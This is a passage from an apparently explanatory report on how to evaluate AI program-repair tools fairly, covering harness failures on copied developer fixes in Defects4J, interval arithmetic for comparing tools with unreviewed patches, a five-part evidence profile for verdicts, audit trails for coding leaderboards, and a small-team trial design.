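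Adding validation cases doesn't fix the problem of drawing them from the wrong source. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) found that 48 validation cases per condition were too few for a precise corrected result. More cases would have narrowed the interval, but the researchers would still have had to assume that error rates measured on one set of cases held for another.

### Checking the harness with copies of the official fix

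The chance that a correct patch passes can also vary between tools, even when they share a harness. Nafis found an easy way to check this. Language models often reproduce the developers' fix exactly, apart from comments and spacing. If the whole fix lies inside the function that the model rewrote, such a copy should pass, so any recorded failure points to a fault in the harness or its environment. An evaluator can count these failures without running anything.

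Nafis counted such copies in published results for 14 model configurations on Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs. Of 1,871 copies, 201 (10.7%) were recorded as failing. On the 51 bugs where both GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA, a model trained for program repair, had produced copies, the recorded failure rate was 33.5% for GPT-4 and 2.5% for RepairLLaMA. Nearly all of GPT-4's failing copies were listed as not compiling. When Nafis re-ran 80 of the recorded failures, 71 gave a clear result, and 68 of those passed.

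If these rates held for all correct patches, two tools that each repaired half of the defects could have pass rates more than 15 points apart. The rates may not hold, because a correct patch with different code can fail for other reasons. Nafis also re-ran a random sample of other failures from the affected configurations, and 147 of the 152 that gave a clear result failed again. Most of the recorded failures were genuine, and the mistaken ones were concentrated among the copies.

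### Comparing tools when some patches have no verdict

Reviewers rarely check every patch. Nafis's method for comparing two tools, mentioned earlier, makes no assumption about the unreviewed patches. In a small example from the same paper, tools A and B each submit one patch for each of four bugs.

| Bug | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Wrong |
| 2 | Same patch as B | Same patch as A |
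| 3 | Passed the tests, not reviewed | Wrong |
| 4 | Wrong | Passed the tests, not reviewed |

Let *a* be 1 if A's unreviewed patch is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and define *b* the same way for B's. The two tools get the same result on bug 2, so A's lead is (1 + *a* − *b*) / 4. This ranges from zero, when *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, to 50 percentage points, when *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. Since the tools could be tied, these results don't establish that A is better.

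The evaluator should test B's patch first, because showing that it is wrong would put A's lead at 25 to 50 points and establish that A is ahead. Showing that A's patch is wrong would leave a range of 0 to 25 points, which still allows a tie.

Without bug 1, A's lead would be (*a* − *b*) / 3. The tools tie if we count both unreviewed patches as wrong or both as correct, but either tool could really be ahead by 33 points. Tests can only show that a patch is wrong, so to establish a winner here, someone would have to show that one of the patches is correct.

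In the Defects4J results, only 3.9% of 55,466 candidate patches had no verdict. Nafis compared a program that chooses among candidates with 16 simpler ways of choosing. The existing verdicts were enough to settle 12 of the comparisons, but not the four with the program's closest rivals. Under the usual convention of counting every unreviewed patch as wrong, the program would have led by 1.0 to 3.1 points in three of those four and tied in the fourth. After further tests, reviews and re-runs, it came out ahead in all four.

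Nafis also counts how many existing verdicts would have to be wrong to reopen a decided comparison. The count was 29 to 64 for the original 12 comparisons but only 2 to 9 for the four close ones, so those four deserve much less trust.

An evaluator can do this arithmetic before running more tests. Two of Nafis's test campaigns took 18.7 hours of computing, 18.1 of them on patches that couldn't have settled any open comparison. Before a later campaign, Nafis published predictions that one of eight open comparisons would be decided and the other seven would stay open, and all eight predictions were right.

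Even when a comparison on one set of bugs has a clear winner, another sample of bugs might favour the other tool, so the evaluator also needs a confidence interval for the difference. Nafis cites a study that found no statistically significant difference between any two adjacent submissions in the top 30 on SWE-bench Verified.

### What to record about each verdict

Two evaluators can reach the same verdict from very different evidence, so Wu and colleagues propose a five-part profile of the evidence behind a verdict. The last column of the table shows this profile for the booking program's patch E.

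| Part of the profile | What to record | Patch E |
|---|---|---|
| Test provenance and exposure | Where each test came from, and what the tool saw of it before choosing its patch | The tool had the target and regression tests, and the evaluator held back the same-day test |
| Behavioural scope | The behaviours and inputs that the tests cover | One forward range, one reversed range and one same-day range |
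| Oracle basis and dependence | The source of the expected results, and anything it shares with the source of the patch | The project's rule for counting days, which the tool didn't write |
| Execution integrity | Software versions, tests that ran, skips, errors, timeouts and repeat runs | All three tests ran to the end in the project's usual environment |
| Label adjudication | Who decided, on what grounds, and any disagreement or doubt | A proof that E matches the reference patch for every range |

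Wu and colleagues don't turn the profile into a score, because strong evidence in one part can't make up for a gap in another. For example, well-designed held-out tests are weak evidence if the harness skipped half of them. For the evaluation as a whole, they also ask for the number of candidate patches, the stopping rule, the budget, the model's training cutoff and any changes to the task descriptions. They haven't yet tested whether two people would fill in the profile the same way, or whether it leads to better decisions.

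### An audit trail for leaderboards

A buyer who reads a score in a product announcement usually sees none of this. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail", and wants the following published with every score:

- how people reviewed the benchmark, and what they removed
- any details that the tests require but the tasks don't mention
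- the steps taken against leaked solutions
- the remaining uncertainty
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro fall short of this standard. According to Ganhotra, the company didn't publish its verdict on each task for either benchmark. Without those verdicts, nobody else can recalculate a model's score on the tasks that OpenAI considered sound.

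Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It didn't describe the tasks or how it had checked them, and it gave no results for other companies' models.

If a company publishes the hidden requirements, future models may train on them. The company could instead show its records to an outside auditor while a benchmark is in use and publish them when it retires the tasks.

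### What a small team can do

A team choosing a repair tool can run a useful trial on about 20 of its own past bugs, even if it has only a handful of unreliable tests. The team should give the tool the code as it was before each fix, without the later history. With so few patches, the code's maintainers can review all of them instead of a sample.

The team should write down what each repair must do before anyone looks at the patches. It can turn each requirement into one test for the bug and one for nearby behaviour that must not change. It should work out the expected results by hand instead of copying them from the existing program. Running the tests on the old code and on the team's own fix shows whether the test results differ between them.

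A new bug has no earlier fix to compare with. Wu and colleagues list four substitutes: explicit rules for what the code must do, tests written from the requirements, checks that existing behaviour hasn't changed, and review by a maintainer. A team without good tests can start with the maintainer's review and run the old and patched programs on a few ordinary inputs. It can then turn each mistake it finds into a permanent test, so the next trial will need less reading.

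The result should be a count, such as 12 correct repairs out of 20. That is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. Twenty bugs are enough to rule out that the tool almost never works, but too few to distinguish it from a tool that repaired 14.
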